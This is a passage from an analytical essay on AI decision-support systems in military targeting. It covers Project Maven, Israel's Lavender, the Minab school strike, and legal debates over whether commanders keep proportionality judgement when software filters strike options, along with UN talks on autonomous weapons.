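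Less is public about the next step, pairing a weapon with each target. In a sworn declaration reported by Task & Purpose, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used AI in sending more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days. This could mean that software helped match munitions with targets, but it does not show that the software compared several weapons for each target or that a commander saw more than one option. Former commanders told Task & Purpose that AI mainly speeds up the analysis of when and where to strike.

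Pentagon policy does not settle how such a system should present options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action.

### Israeli systems

Israel has for years used systems such as Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. The Israeli military says that people are meaningfully involved before any attack on a target these systems suggest. Its procedures limit the systems to gathering intelligence early in the preparation of a target. Intelligence officers, engineers and legal advisers then review the suggestion, and only a military commander can decide to use force. The commander is supposed to start from the underlying evidence, including sensor data, the times of images and intercepted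 communications, and add professional judgement.

Some people who have used the systems give a different account. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine, about spending about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender had marked. The two accounts differ on how carefully people check, but in both a person accepts or rejects a suggested target, which is nearer to level 4 than to level 3. Neither account describes a commander comparing several ways of attacking the same target.

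### The pace of the Iran war

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute. That averages one target every 86 seconds in the first 24 hours and about one every four minutes over the 38 days.

Neither average is the time a commander had for a decision. The 86 seconds is the interval between strikes, and many commanders and staffs work in parallel. If each of 1,000 targets needed two hours of review, 84 teams working around the clock could finish in a day. Planners can also study a fixed target, such as a naval base, in peacetime, and a senior commander can approve a whole list of targets at once.

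The averages also do not show that anyone spent two hours on a target. Establishing that would require knowing how many people approved strikes and how long they spent. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but shortening a search through intelligence reports is much less worrying than shortening a commander's review. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

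### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building was inside the military compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

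The cause is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

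Outdated intelligence would not by itself implicate AI, because a staff working entirely by hand could have made the same mistake if the target file still listed the school as part of the base. AI could have made the mistake more likely by leaving less time to check the file, or less likely by comparing the file with recent images. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

A choice among several options would probably not have helped. Because the school was listed as a military building, a planning system would have estimated few or no civilian deaths from any weapon. If it estimated none, the weapon with the greatest military advantage would dominate the others, and the commander would see a single plan that looked perfectly safe for civilians. The protection has to come earlier, from the duty to verify that the target is what it is listed as.

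### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Maven's algorithms reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi finds no evidence that they reduced civilian harm there. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. These figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version of Shabibi's findings published with The Intercept.

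The increase in strikes accounts for most of the 54 additional deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the additional deaths. But Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened an earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. At about the same time, officers lower in the chain of command gained the authority to approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without Maven.

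The early algorithms were also poor. Bot Mutiny cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and they are weak evidence about the version of Maven that the military used in 2026. A fair test would compare strikes made with Maven to similar strikes made without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

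## Two kinds of discretion and which one the commander keeps

Lawyers use the word "discretion" for two different powers. A system that gives a commander strikes A, B and C from the worked example leaves the commander much more of one power than of the other. The commander may launch any of the three, so it seems natural to say that the commander still has discretion, and an armed force defending such a system would probably say so.

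### Choosing an end and judging a tackle

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, in *The Legal Process* (1958), an influential set of American teaching materials, define discretion as the power to choose between courses of action that are each "thought of as permissible". Aharon Barak, later president of Israel's Supreme Court, defines it almost identically in *Judicial Discretion* (1989), as the power to choose among several lawful alternatives. A person with this kind of discretion, discretion to choose, can make a foolish choice but not an unlawful one.

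In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin says an official has discretion in a weak sense when nobody could apply the relevant standard mechanically. His example is a sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol. Experience is hard to compare, so the sergeant has to use judgement, but the order still determines what counts as a mistake. A sergeant told to take any five men would have discretion in the strong sense, because the order would contain no standard for picking them. People could still criticise the sergeant for picking carelessly or out of spite.

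Dworkin's weak sense is discretion in applying a standard, and his strong sense is close to what Hart and Sacks had in mind.

Football involves both kinds of discretion. The captain who wins the toss may either choose which goal to attack or take the kick-off. Both options are within the rules, even if attacking into a gale is a bad idea. The referee must send off any player who uses "excessive force" in a tackle. No formula defines excessive force and good referees disagree about it, but a referee who sends off a player for a gentle tackle has made a mistake.

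Many such mistakes stand. In matches with video review, the video officials may step in only for a "clear and obvious error", and the referee usually can't change a decision once play has restarted. The referee has the authority to decide even when the decision is wrong. Dworkin counts this kind of final say as another weak sense of discretion.

Like a referee, the commander has to judge whether a strike is excessive, and like a captain, the commander has to choose among the strikes that are not. If a computer did all the judging and left the commander only the choosing, one could still truthfully say that the commander had discretion.

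Dworkin thought that even a hard case usually has one right answer, which a judge may fail to find, while Barak thinks that some hard cases have several lawful outcomes. The same disagreement arises over whether civilian harm is "excessive", and the main legal texts don't resolve it as clearly as people who quote them suggest.

### A margin of judgement

The ICRC's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols* (1987), the standard guide to the treaty text, accepts that the rules on attacks leave a "fairly broad margin of judgement". Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that the Commentary also asks for more than a subjective evaluation and calls for good faith and common sense. This suggests that the commander is meant to look for a correct answer, and that not every answer within the margin is correct.

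The Commentary also says that when commanders are unsure whether the harm would be disproportionate, the interests of civilians should prevail. This fits badly with the idea that a close case has two lawful answers. A commander who followed the advice would have to call off a doubtful attack, and so would use a lot of judgment within the margin but have very little choice. Not all states have accepted the advice as binding, and it isn't in the treaty. But anyone who relies on the Commentary to support the margin should accept this advice too.

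### The report on the NATO bombing

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia during the conflict over Kosovo, killing about 500 civilians. In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) not to investigate the bombing. Its report refers to discretion in two places.

Commanders and aircrew have a duty to check that a target is military, and the committee says they need "some range of discretion" in deciding which of their resources to use and how. This is mostly discretion to choose. If a drone and a patrol could each confirm a target equally well, there is no legal reason to prefer either. But the passage doesn't extend the same discretion to deciding how many deaths are excessive.

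The committee begins its discussion of proportionality with two easy cases. Bombing a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers is plainly unlawful. An ammunition dump is not immune from attack just because a farmer is ploughing nearby. Between these extremes, the committee doubts that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. Even commanders with different training and combat experience would not always agree. The committee proposes using the values of the "reasonable military commander".

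That solution is a standard that a particular commander can fail to meet. The committee adds that close cases leave "room for argument", as one would expect if people were trying to get something right. By contrast, nobody argues about whether the captain was entitled to pick the north end. Still, the committee never says that only one answer is correct. Its report is compatible with Barak's view as well as Dworkin's, and shows at most that reasonable people differ.

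The committee was also looking for possible crimes, which is a narrower job than deciding what the law permits. The crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, so an honest but careless misjudgement would not be enough. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court similarly makes an attack a war crime only if the civilian harm is "clearly" excessive, a word that Additional Protocol I doesn't use. An attack can therefore break the law of armed conflict without exposing anyone to prosecution.

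In the bombing of a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, the first bomb hit a passenger train that had moved onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that hit the train too. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack involved an element of recklessness, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. The case fell below the committee's threshold for investigating, but that doesn't establish that launching the second bomb and holding it back were equally lawful.

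### The Targeted Killings judgment

Barak's own judgment in the Targeted Killings case (2006) gives the best support for the view that there can be several right answers. Human rights groups had asked the Israeli Supreme Court to stop the army from killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court neither approved nor banned the practice as a whole, but required each attack to meet conditions, including proportionality towards bystanders. Barak gave two clear cases. Soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from a porch even if a neighbour is hit, but the law forbids an air strike on the sniper's building that harms scores of residents.

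For cases in between, Barak writes that proportionality is not a precise standard and that there are sometimes several ways to satisfy it. This creates a "zone of proportionality". The court guards its borders, and the executive decides within them. If several decisions satisfy the standard, a commander makes no mistake by choosing any of them, which is the discretion Barak described in the book.

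But Barak also writes as a judge reviewing someone else's decision. On military matters, the court asks whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision, not whether the judges would have made it. This is closer to the video official looking for an obvious error. A court may defer because officers know more about fighting than judges do, even if it believes one answer was legally better.

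Both strands are in the judgment, and it would be wrong to drop either. Barak's zone does contain real choices, but the commander has to judge whether a strike falls inside it before any court does, usually with less time and worse information.

### What a series of strikes can reveal

The difference between a margin of right answers and a margin of merely excusable ones matters in practice when commanders make similar decisions repeatedly. A captain can choose to attack the north end in a hundred matches without doing anything wrong, but a referee who decides a hundred borderline tackles in favour of the home side is probably biased, even if each decision was defensible.

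An ICTY trial chamber raised a similar possibility for attacks in its Kupreškić judgment of January 2000. The judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law, even if none seemed unlawful alone. The committee on the NATO bombing was sceptical. It thought that individually lawful attacks don't add up to a crime merely because there are many of them, and that the judges must have meant an overall comparison of civilian victims with the campaign's goals.

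The two positions can be reconciled. If every attack was lawful, the committee is right. But "in the grey area" may only mean that nobody can show that a particular attack was excessive, in which case a long series of such attacks can be evidence that some were. Commanders who pick A every time, over hundreds of lists like the one in the example, would deserve the same suspicion as the referee, but the pattern would look innocent if the screen described all three strikes as lawful.

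### What the system has already decided

By the time the commander sees A, B and C, the system has settled most of the questions that call for legal judgement.

| Decision | Kind of discretion | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a strike excessive? | Applying a standard | Whoever writes the system's legal tests |
| Which exchange rates are reasonable? | Applying a standard | Whoever sets w between 3 and 12 |
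| A, B or C? | Choosing, if the law permits all three | The commander |
| Should there be a strike at all? | Choosing | The commander, if "no strike" stays on the screen |

The ICTY committee thought that people might have to settle the relative values case by case, and that the answers might differ depending on who decides. A system with a fixed range settles much of this in advance. Its designers can't know whether the command post will matter more on the day of the strike because an enemy brigade is about to move. The estimates of military advantage may reflect the change, but the legal tests and the range will stay the same unless someone changes them.

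The people who set the range also have to choose how to interpret the law. JCFA, a think tank in Jerusalem, distinguishes a human rights model of proportionality, which favours the civilians at risk, from a contractual model, which puts the state's interests first. It suggests that a third, administrative model may be more suitable than either. A designer who preferred the human rights model would presumably set w higher than one who preferred the contractual model, though both could describe their range as reasonable.

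The commander still does some of the weighing. Choosing A over C means accepting an exchange rate of less than 8 points per expected death, and the commander makes that choice, not the software. But without the system, a commander considering A would also have to decide whether six expected deaths are excessive. The system presents A as having already passed that test, so the commander only has to choose among three strikes marked acceptable. A commander who thinks A is excessive must still refuse to launch it, but the system doesn't prompt the commander to make that judgment.

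### The argument that the commander's discretion survives

A defender of the system could argue as follows.

1. The law permits every strike in the set.
2. Discretion is freedom to choose among permitted acts.
3. The commander is free to choose any strike in the set.
4. Therefore the commander keeps the discretion that the law gives.

The third premise is true by design, at least formally. Nothing stops the commander from pressing any of the three buttons.

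The second premise is true of discretion to choose but false of discretion in applying a standard. The Commentary's margin of judgement and the ICTY committee's reasonable commander both concern working out which attacks are lawful. The premise's definition of discretion would be fair if someone else did that work and commanders only had to pick from the resulting list. Because the definition leaves this work out, the argument can't show that the commander still does it.

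Courts have the last word on the borders, so a defender might answer, with Barak, that the commander never had authority over them. But most attacks never reach a court, and a court that does review one looks at a decision already made. If software applies the borders and the commander then chooses within them, a court may later find that the commander never judged what was proportionate.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. The premises show only that the commander has some discretion, which would still be true if the system had left out a dozen other lawful strikes. The commander would keep all the discretion the law gives only if the set contained every strike the law permits.

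Removing D leaves the commander's lawful options unchanged here, because the precautions rule D out if B, which dominates it, is feasible. Removing "no strike" does take away a lawful option. E is harder to classify. It passes the legal tests on its own, and the system removes it only because of the permitted range. Removing it may correctly apply the precautions, or it may be a policy that goes further than the law.

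### When the law requires the least harmful strike

The first premise also faces a difficulty, because the duty to take feasible precautions may forbid some of the options even if A, B and C are all proportionate. A is expected to kill six people, B four and C one. If this duty requires C, the law does not permit A or B, and the commander can choose only whether to attack.

On the strictest reading, the treaty requires C whenever C is practically possible, because it uses the word "minimise" and C has the smallest toll of any strike. But the same reasoning would require a strike worth one point of advantage if it were expected to kill nobody, and few armed forces accept that they must use a weapon that barely works.

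On the most permissive reading, the duty applies only when a safer method would achieve about the same result. Article 57(3) sets a comparable rule for choosing between targets, where the military advantage has to be "similar". A commander would then have to reject D but could keep A, B and C, because moving from A to C gives up 40 of 90 points. However, Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which covers weapons and tactics, doesn't contain the word "similar", which weakens this reading.

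Most official explanations of "feasible" lie between the two. The United Kingdom and several other states have declared that it means practicable or practically possible, taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the factors that may affect feasibility. Under these explanations, an attacker must give up some advantage to spare civilians, but not an unlimited amount.

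The Targeted Killings judgment takes a similar approach to a related problem. Relying partly on Israeli domestic law, Barak held that soldiers should arrest rather than kill a civilian who is taking part in the fighting, if they can do so without too great a risk to their own lives. The rule protects the target rather than bystanders, but it also requires a real military sacrifice and limits it.

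The effect on the size of the set depends on how much advantage the law requires the attacker to sacrifice. Suppose the attacker must switch to a safer strike whenever doing so gives up no more than a certain number of advantage points per expected death avoided. Two strikes tie when that number equals the advantage lost per expected death avoided by switching to the safer one, which is 10 points for A and B, 8 for A and C, about 6.7 for B and C, and 1.25 for E and A.

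| Sacrifice required per expected death avoided | Strikes the law still permits |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.25 points | A, B, C and E |
| From 1.25 to about 6.7 points | A, B and C |
| From about 6.7 to 8 points | A and C |
| 8 points or more | C |

The first premise therefore holds in this example only if the required sacrifice is less than about 6.7 points. The law doesn't specify a figure. Someone could defend 5 or 9 with equal sincerity, and if the figure is 9, two of the three strikes the system offers the commander would be unlawful.

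This also changes the commander's final choice. If the law clearly requires C, the commander has no choice to make. If it is unclear whether the law requires C, a commander who picks A has to judge that switching to C was not feasible, and could be wrong. The commander would then be applying a legal standard, and it would be misleading for the screen to present the three strikes as equally permitted. The commander has the free choice that the argument describes only if the required sacrifice is clearly small.

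The precautions can forbid A because C would kill fewer people, but they never forbid C because A would achieve more. The permitted range of weights can rule out either option. A range from 3 to 7, for example, leaves only A, although B and C are lawful and safer for civilians. A superior officer may have good military reasons to insist on A, but that would be a military order, and the system should not present it as the result of a legal filter.

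A range built only to reflect the precautions would therefore have a lower limit and no upper limit, so no setting could remove a strike for being too careful with civilian lives. A lower limit of 3 would leave A, B, C and "no strike", which is the original list plus the option that the system wrongly dropped. Raising the limit to 9 would leave C and "no strike".

### More objective law and a smaller margin

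Giving the commander less discretion might be a gain rather than a loss. Discretion in applying a standard includes the freedom to apply it badly, and civilians suffer most of the harm when that happens.

Vestner argues that AI will make the law of targeting more objective whether or not anyone intends it. Software can't act on a word such as "excessive" or "feasible" until someone turns it into a number. The treaty requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat the person as one, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. An armed force using AI might decide that 80% certainty counts as no doubt. Vestner expects this kind of statistical certainty to replace the standard of the reasonable commander.

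The effect could spread beyond the software. According to Vestner, people who work with these systems could come to use the same thresholds themselves, partly because a single set of definitions is simpler for an organisation. Vestner finds this more plausible than a special law of targeting that applies only to computers, which some lawyers have imagined. Allies that fight together would also have to share their numbers, which could become common standards. States may resist this, since vague rules leave them more freedom.

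There is a reasonable case that civilians would benefit, though Vestner does not claim this. With w no lower than 3, a commander who cares very little about civilian deaths never gets the chance to launch E. Outsiders could also criticise a published threshold before anyone used it, which they can't do with a judgement in a commander's head. And a commander who is tired or angry after losing soldiers would face the same limit as on any other day.

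Some of the thresholds would be bad, though. Vestner suggests that a precaution with less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm might count as not feasible if it conflicts sharply with military needs. Suppose a warning has a 15% chance of emptying a building where 40 people would otherwise die. It would save six lives on average and still fall below the threshold, while a precaution with a 90% chance of saving one person would pass. A human commander might well see that the warning was worth more, but the threshold would leave the commander no occasion to compare the two.

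Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, is more worried about this development, because decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to arithmetic, so that a strike can have an algorithmic justification and still break the law. Dorsey points out that the trend is older than AI. Armed forces have used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike typically needs higher-level approval. It was a rule about who decides, but a commander can easily come to treat every strike below the number as acceptable. If the cut-off is ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians for a trivial gain needs no special approval, although it is plainly excessive.

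Better software can make estimates of civilian deaths more accurate, but a threshold for "excessive" can give every commander the same answer without that answer being correct. Vestner's prediction that the law will become more objective is convincing in the sense that commanders will apply it more uniformly. Whether the uniform answers are better than the ones commanders now give depends on who chooses the threshold, and an armed force in the middle of a war has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

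The benefit to civilians also depends on which part of the margin the system takes away. A commander who can't launch E is less able to harm civilians, but one who never sees C because the range stops at 7 can't choose the careful option even if they want to. A system could remove the first power and leave the second by letting the commander be stricter than the software but never more permissive. The commander could then reject a strike that passed every test, or call up a less harmful one that the system had dropped, but could not restore a strike that the system had ruled excessive.

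## Whether the law requires a human to do the weighing

Even a commander who is free to be stricter than the software relies on it to judge first whether a strike such as A is excessive. Some lawyers think the law reserves that judgement for people. If they are right, better estimates and a more careful choice of w would not make the design lawful, because the software would still be making the judgement.

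### The argument against the design

The argument has three premises:

1. The duty not to launch an excessive attack falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. That duty includes judging whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
3. Adopting the verdict of a machine's filter does not discharge the duty.

A commander who picks from the filtered list and does no other weighing has therefore not complied with the law. Even if every lawyer who reviewed strike C afterwards agreed that it was proportionate, the commander would still have failed in a duty by launching it solely on the basis of the software's assessment.

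Taylor Woodcock, an international law researcher, makes a detailed case for the second and third premises. As the Asser Institute (2023) summarises it, a proportionality assessment is contextual, qualitative and value-laden, and current decision-support systems cannot make such judgements. The value of hitting a base depends on what is happening around it that week, but a machine-learning model assesses the case by its resemblance to patterns in old data. There is no common measure for comparing the military value of the strike with the harm to people living beside the base. Deciding how much weight to give those people's lives is partly a moral matter, which Woodcock thinks software cannot understand.

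Woodcock therefore considers software unfit for purpose if it recommends a verdict on proportionality. Software that only supplies information, such as a count of residents, can still influence a commander's legal reasoning through what it selects and how reliable it looks. Woodcock uses the term "choice architectures" for the way a system presents choices and so influences the person making them. Marking strike options A, B and C as having passed the legal tests influences the commander in this way.

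Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the simplest version of the design, because the filter in the worked example learned nothing from old data and a person chose the range for w. The criticism about context still holds, because the designers fixed that range before anyone knew about the command post.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey worries that numbers displace judgement even when a person formally decides. Dorsey traces the habit to the Vietnam War, when the American military measured its progress in the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored places on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective, people manipulated the data, and the scores failed to capture conditions on the ground. A planning system could repeat the mistake by counting deaths and ignoring displacement, lost livelihoods and mental harm, all of which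 Dorsey thinks belong in the assessment. Its output would look precise, and a commander working at the software's pace would have little time to ask what it left out. Over time, commanders who defer to such outputs might also lose the skill of weighing for themselves.

Dorsey and Marta Bo, another specialist in the law of armed conflict, also address the order of the legal steps. Dorsey argues that an attacker should first take every feasible precaution, and turn to proportionality only if some civilian harm remains. An armed force that starts with proportionality tends to look for a justification for the harm instead of ways to avoid it. The order affects the people who think up the options, because once three strikes have passed the proportionality test, nobody has much reason to suggest a fourth that begins with a warning to the residents. The order in which software runs its tests may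 not matter much, since the commander sees only the result.

Woodcock and Dorsey explain how judgement could weaken, but they do not measure how often it does. Their legal claim also depends on all three premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

### Whether the people who set the weights are planners

The first premise is correct, but it may not help the critics, because the treaty refers to people who plan as well as people who decide. An official who sets w between 3 and 12, or a lawyer who approves the system's legal tests, might count as a planner. In that case, people with the legal duty would have done the weighing, but earlier and in general terms.

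This reply is weakest when the official is furthest from the strike. The duty concerns "an attack", and someone who sets a range in January for every strike in the coming year is not planning any particular attack. Article 57(2)(b) creates a bigger difficulty, because it requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. If a school bus breaks down outside the office building ten minutes before the bombs fall, only someone following that strike can call it off, not the official who set the range.

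The reply is stronger if a senior officer sets the range for one operation, knowing the enemy, the area and the purpose of the strikes, because that officer is plainly planning attacks. But setting the range can only narrow what the commander has to judge, since the facts may change afterwards.

### A forbidden result or a required judgement

The treaty supports the second premise less clearly than its proponents suggest. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners and commanders to refrain from launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. A commander complies by not launching such attacks, and the clause prescribes no mental process. When the drafters wanted to require an activity, they could do so explicitly, as in Article 57(2)(a)(i), which requires the same people to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are lawful.

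On this reading, a commander who launches C without thinking has not broken the proportionality rule, just as a driver who never looks at the speedometer but stays under the limit has not sped.

However, Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, which seems much more like a duty about conduct than a ban on a result. Similarly, a driver who never looks at the road is careless even if nothing happens. In its 2003 Galić judgment, an ICTY trial chamber came close to combining the two ideas. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. This test does not depend on what the commander actually thought, but it does not protect a commander who trusts the filter and fails to read a report that refugees have moved into the apartment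 block.

Woodcock answers that the law of armed conflict regulates effects but is also meant to limit harm through open standards that demand a certain quality of decision. This plausibly explains why states wrote "excessive" into the treaty instead of a number. It is less convincing as proof that a strike with proportionate effects can still break the proportionality rule.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that whoever launches a strike must be able to notice if it is excessive, and must stop it if it is. A commander could meet that requirement without weighing everything from scratch, but not by treating the software's assessment as final.

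### Relying on other people's work

Defenders of the design can answer the third premise by pointing out that commanders have always relied on others. Commanders do not count residents or calculate blast effects themselves, and they used collateral damage software long before the current AI systems. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to them. A commander who accepts a competent lawyer's opinion that a strike is proportionate has not obviously neglected a duty. Relying on a well-tested filter might be just as reasonable, particularly if the alternative is relying on an exhausted captain.

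Testing can justify relying on a filter to predict deaths, but not to judge whether they are too many. An armed force can check factual estimates such as "six people will probably die" against the results of a few hundred strikes. No comparable check exists for "six deaths are not too many". Tests can show that the software applies the range correctly, or that its verdicts match those of experienced commanders in exercises, but not that 3 is the right lower limit for w. The long-standing use of collateral damage estimates is therefore a good precedent for relying on the system's predictions, but not its verdicts.

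Even the predictions may have been tested less than the argument requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. Engineers struggle to apply formal verification to probabilistic systems, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which provide only partial evidence. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to the next.

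The same briefing argues that an attacker who chooses a faster way of fighting cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This seems right, because otherwise an armed force could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software, and a commander with forty seconds to choose would have weaker duties to civilians than one with an hour.

### What a staff officer can answer

If a major on the commander's staff did the filtering and brought three plans out of three hundred, the commander would still not see the other 297. If that were enough to make the arrangement unlawful, ordinary staff work would be unlawful too.

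The difference is that the commander can question the major. If the commander asks why the list has no night strike, the major might explain that the team assumed the workshop next door stays open, and then realise that nobody checked. The major can also raise a doubt the commander wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as that the estimate of residents comes from a pre-war census. Either exchange could change the list before anyone launches a strike.

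Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why people cannot question an AI output in the same way. The system may produce no readable reasoning, or its users may not know what data went into it. Several components may interact in ways nobody can follow. Secrecy, poor documentation and lack of time can also make questioning harder.

These problems are serious for a machine-learning model that estimates deaths or military advantage, but much less serious for the step that compares options. The software could report that it removed E because choosing A instead gives up only five points of advantage and avoids four deaths. It could do this for every option it removed, while a major might barely remember why the team dropped plan 214. A well-designed filter can therefore give a better explanation than a person of why an option was removed.

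The filter cannot show why 3 is the lowest reasonable exchange rate. Only the people who chose the number can defend it, so the commander needs to know who they are and how to reach them. A language model attached to the screen could produce a fluent explanation, but it would be worthless unless it matched their actual reasons.

The major also shares the commander's legal duty as a person who plans attacks, and may refuse to take part and may face a court martial. Ten majors in different headquarters will make different mistakes, while a filter used in all ten will repeat the same mistake, although a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct.

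The third premise therefore depends on how the commander uses the system. A commander treats the filter as advice if they can see what it removed, can question whoever set the range, and still ask whether the chosen strike is excessive. That is close to relying on staff, which the law permits. The critics are largely right about a commander who sees three approved strikes and has no way to find out how they were selected.

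### What governments have agreed

Most of the official positions on human judgement concern autonomous weapons, and few of them reach a system that offers options to a commander.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes tools that help people decide.

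The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. An interim draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes closest to supporting the critics' second premise. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including a human assessment of legal obligations, and for states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. But the draft uses "should" for both measures and "must" for some others.

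The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down". At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. The group's chair did not reply directly, but had already told the meeting that the agreed elements still require control and human judgement.

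Governments disagree about what that requirement adds. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. The three-plan system falls outside this definition as long as a commander has to choose before anything launches. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out a complication. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon. That excluded, for example, a weather station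 that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording covers components merely "operating together", and it depends on what the combination can do.

An armed force might connect the same planning program to a commander's screen and to a drone that can attack by itself. On Sari's reading, the program could then count as part of an autonomous weapon and might need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. Sari is not sure that governments intended this.

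Under another clause of the December 2025 draft, a weapon can still be autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. By the same logic, if the permitted range reduced the commander's list to one strike and the system launched it, the official who set the range would not have supplied the missing human intervention.

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide later whether it should be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United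 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night, but that both were gone by half past three. The Swiss president of the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

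A separate UN process does cover decision support. Governments and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. One of its conditions for lifting the moratorium is a guarantee that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice with a person only nominally in charge.

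| Rules or talks | Status | Does it cover a list of strikes offered to a commander? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binding on its parties | Yes, because it covers attacks however people plan them |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Pentagon policy | No |
| Expert group's report of September 2026 | Agreed elements, not binding | Only if the software counts as part of an autonomous weapon |
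| Instrument planned for 2027–2028 | Undrafted, legal form undecided | Probably not |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Discussion only | Yes |

For now, then, the legality of the design depends almost entirely on rules that governments wrote in 1977.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose the commander picks A, six people die as the system estimated, and an investigation concludes that the command post was not worth six lives. The state may have to answer for the strike even if no individual has committed a crime.

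Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. An injured family would not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. It also would not matter whether the mistake was in the commander's judgement, the range for w or a line of code, because the state's armed forces launched the strike. The expert group's December 2025 draft applies the same principle to autonomous weapons, stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

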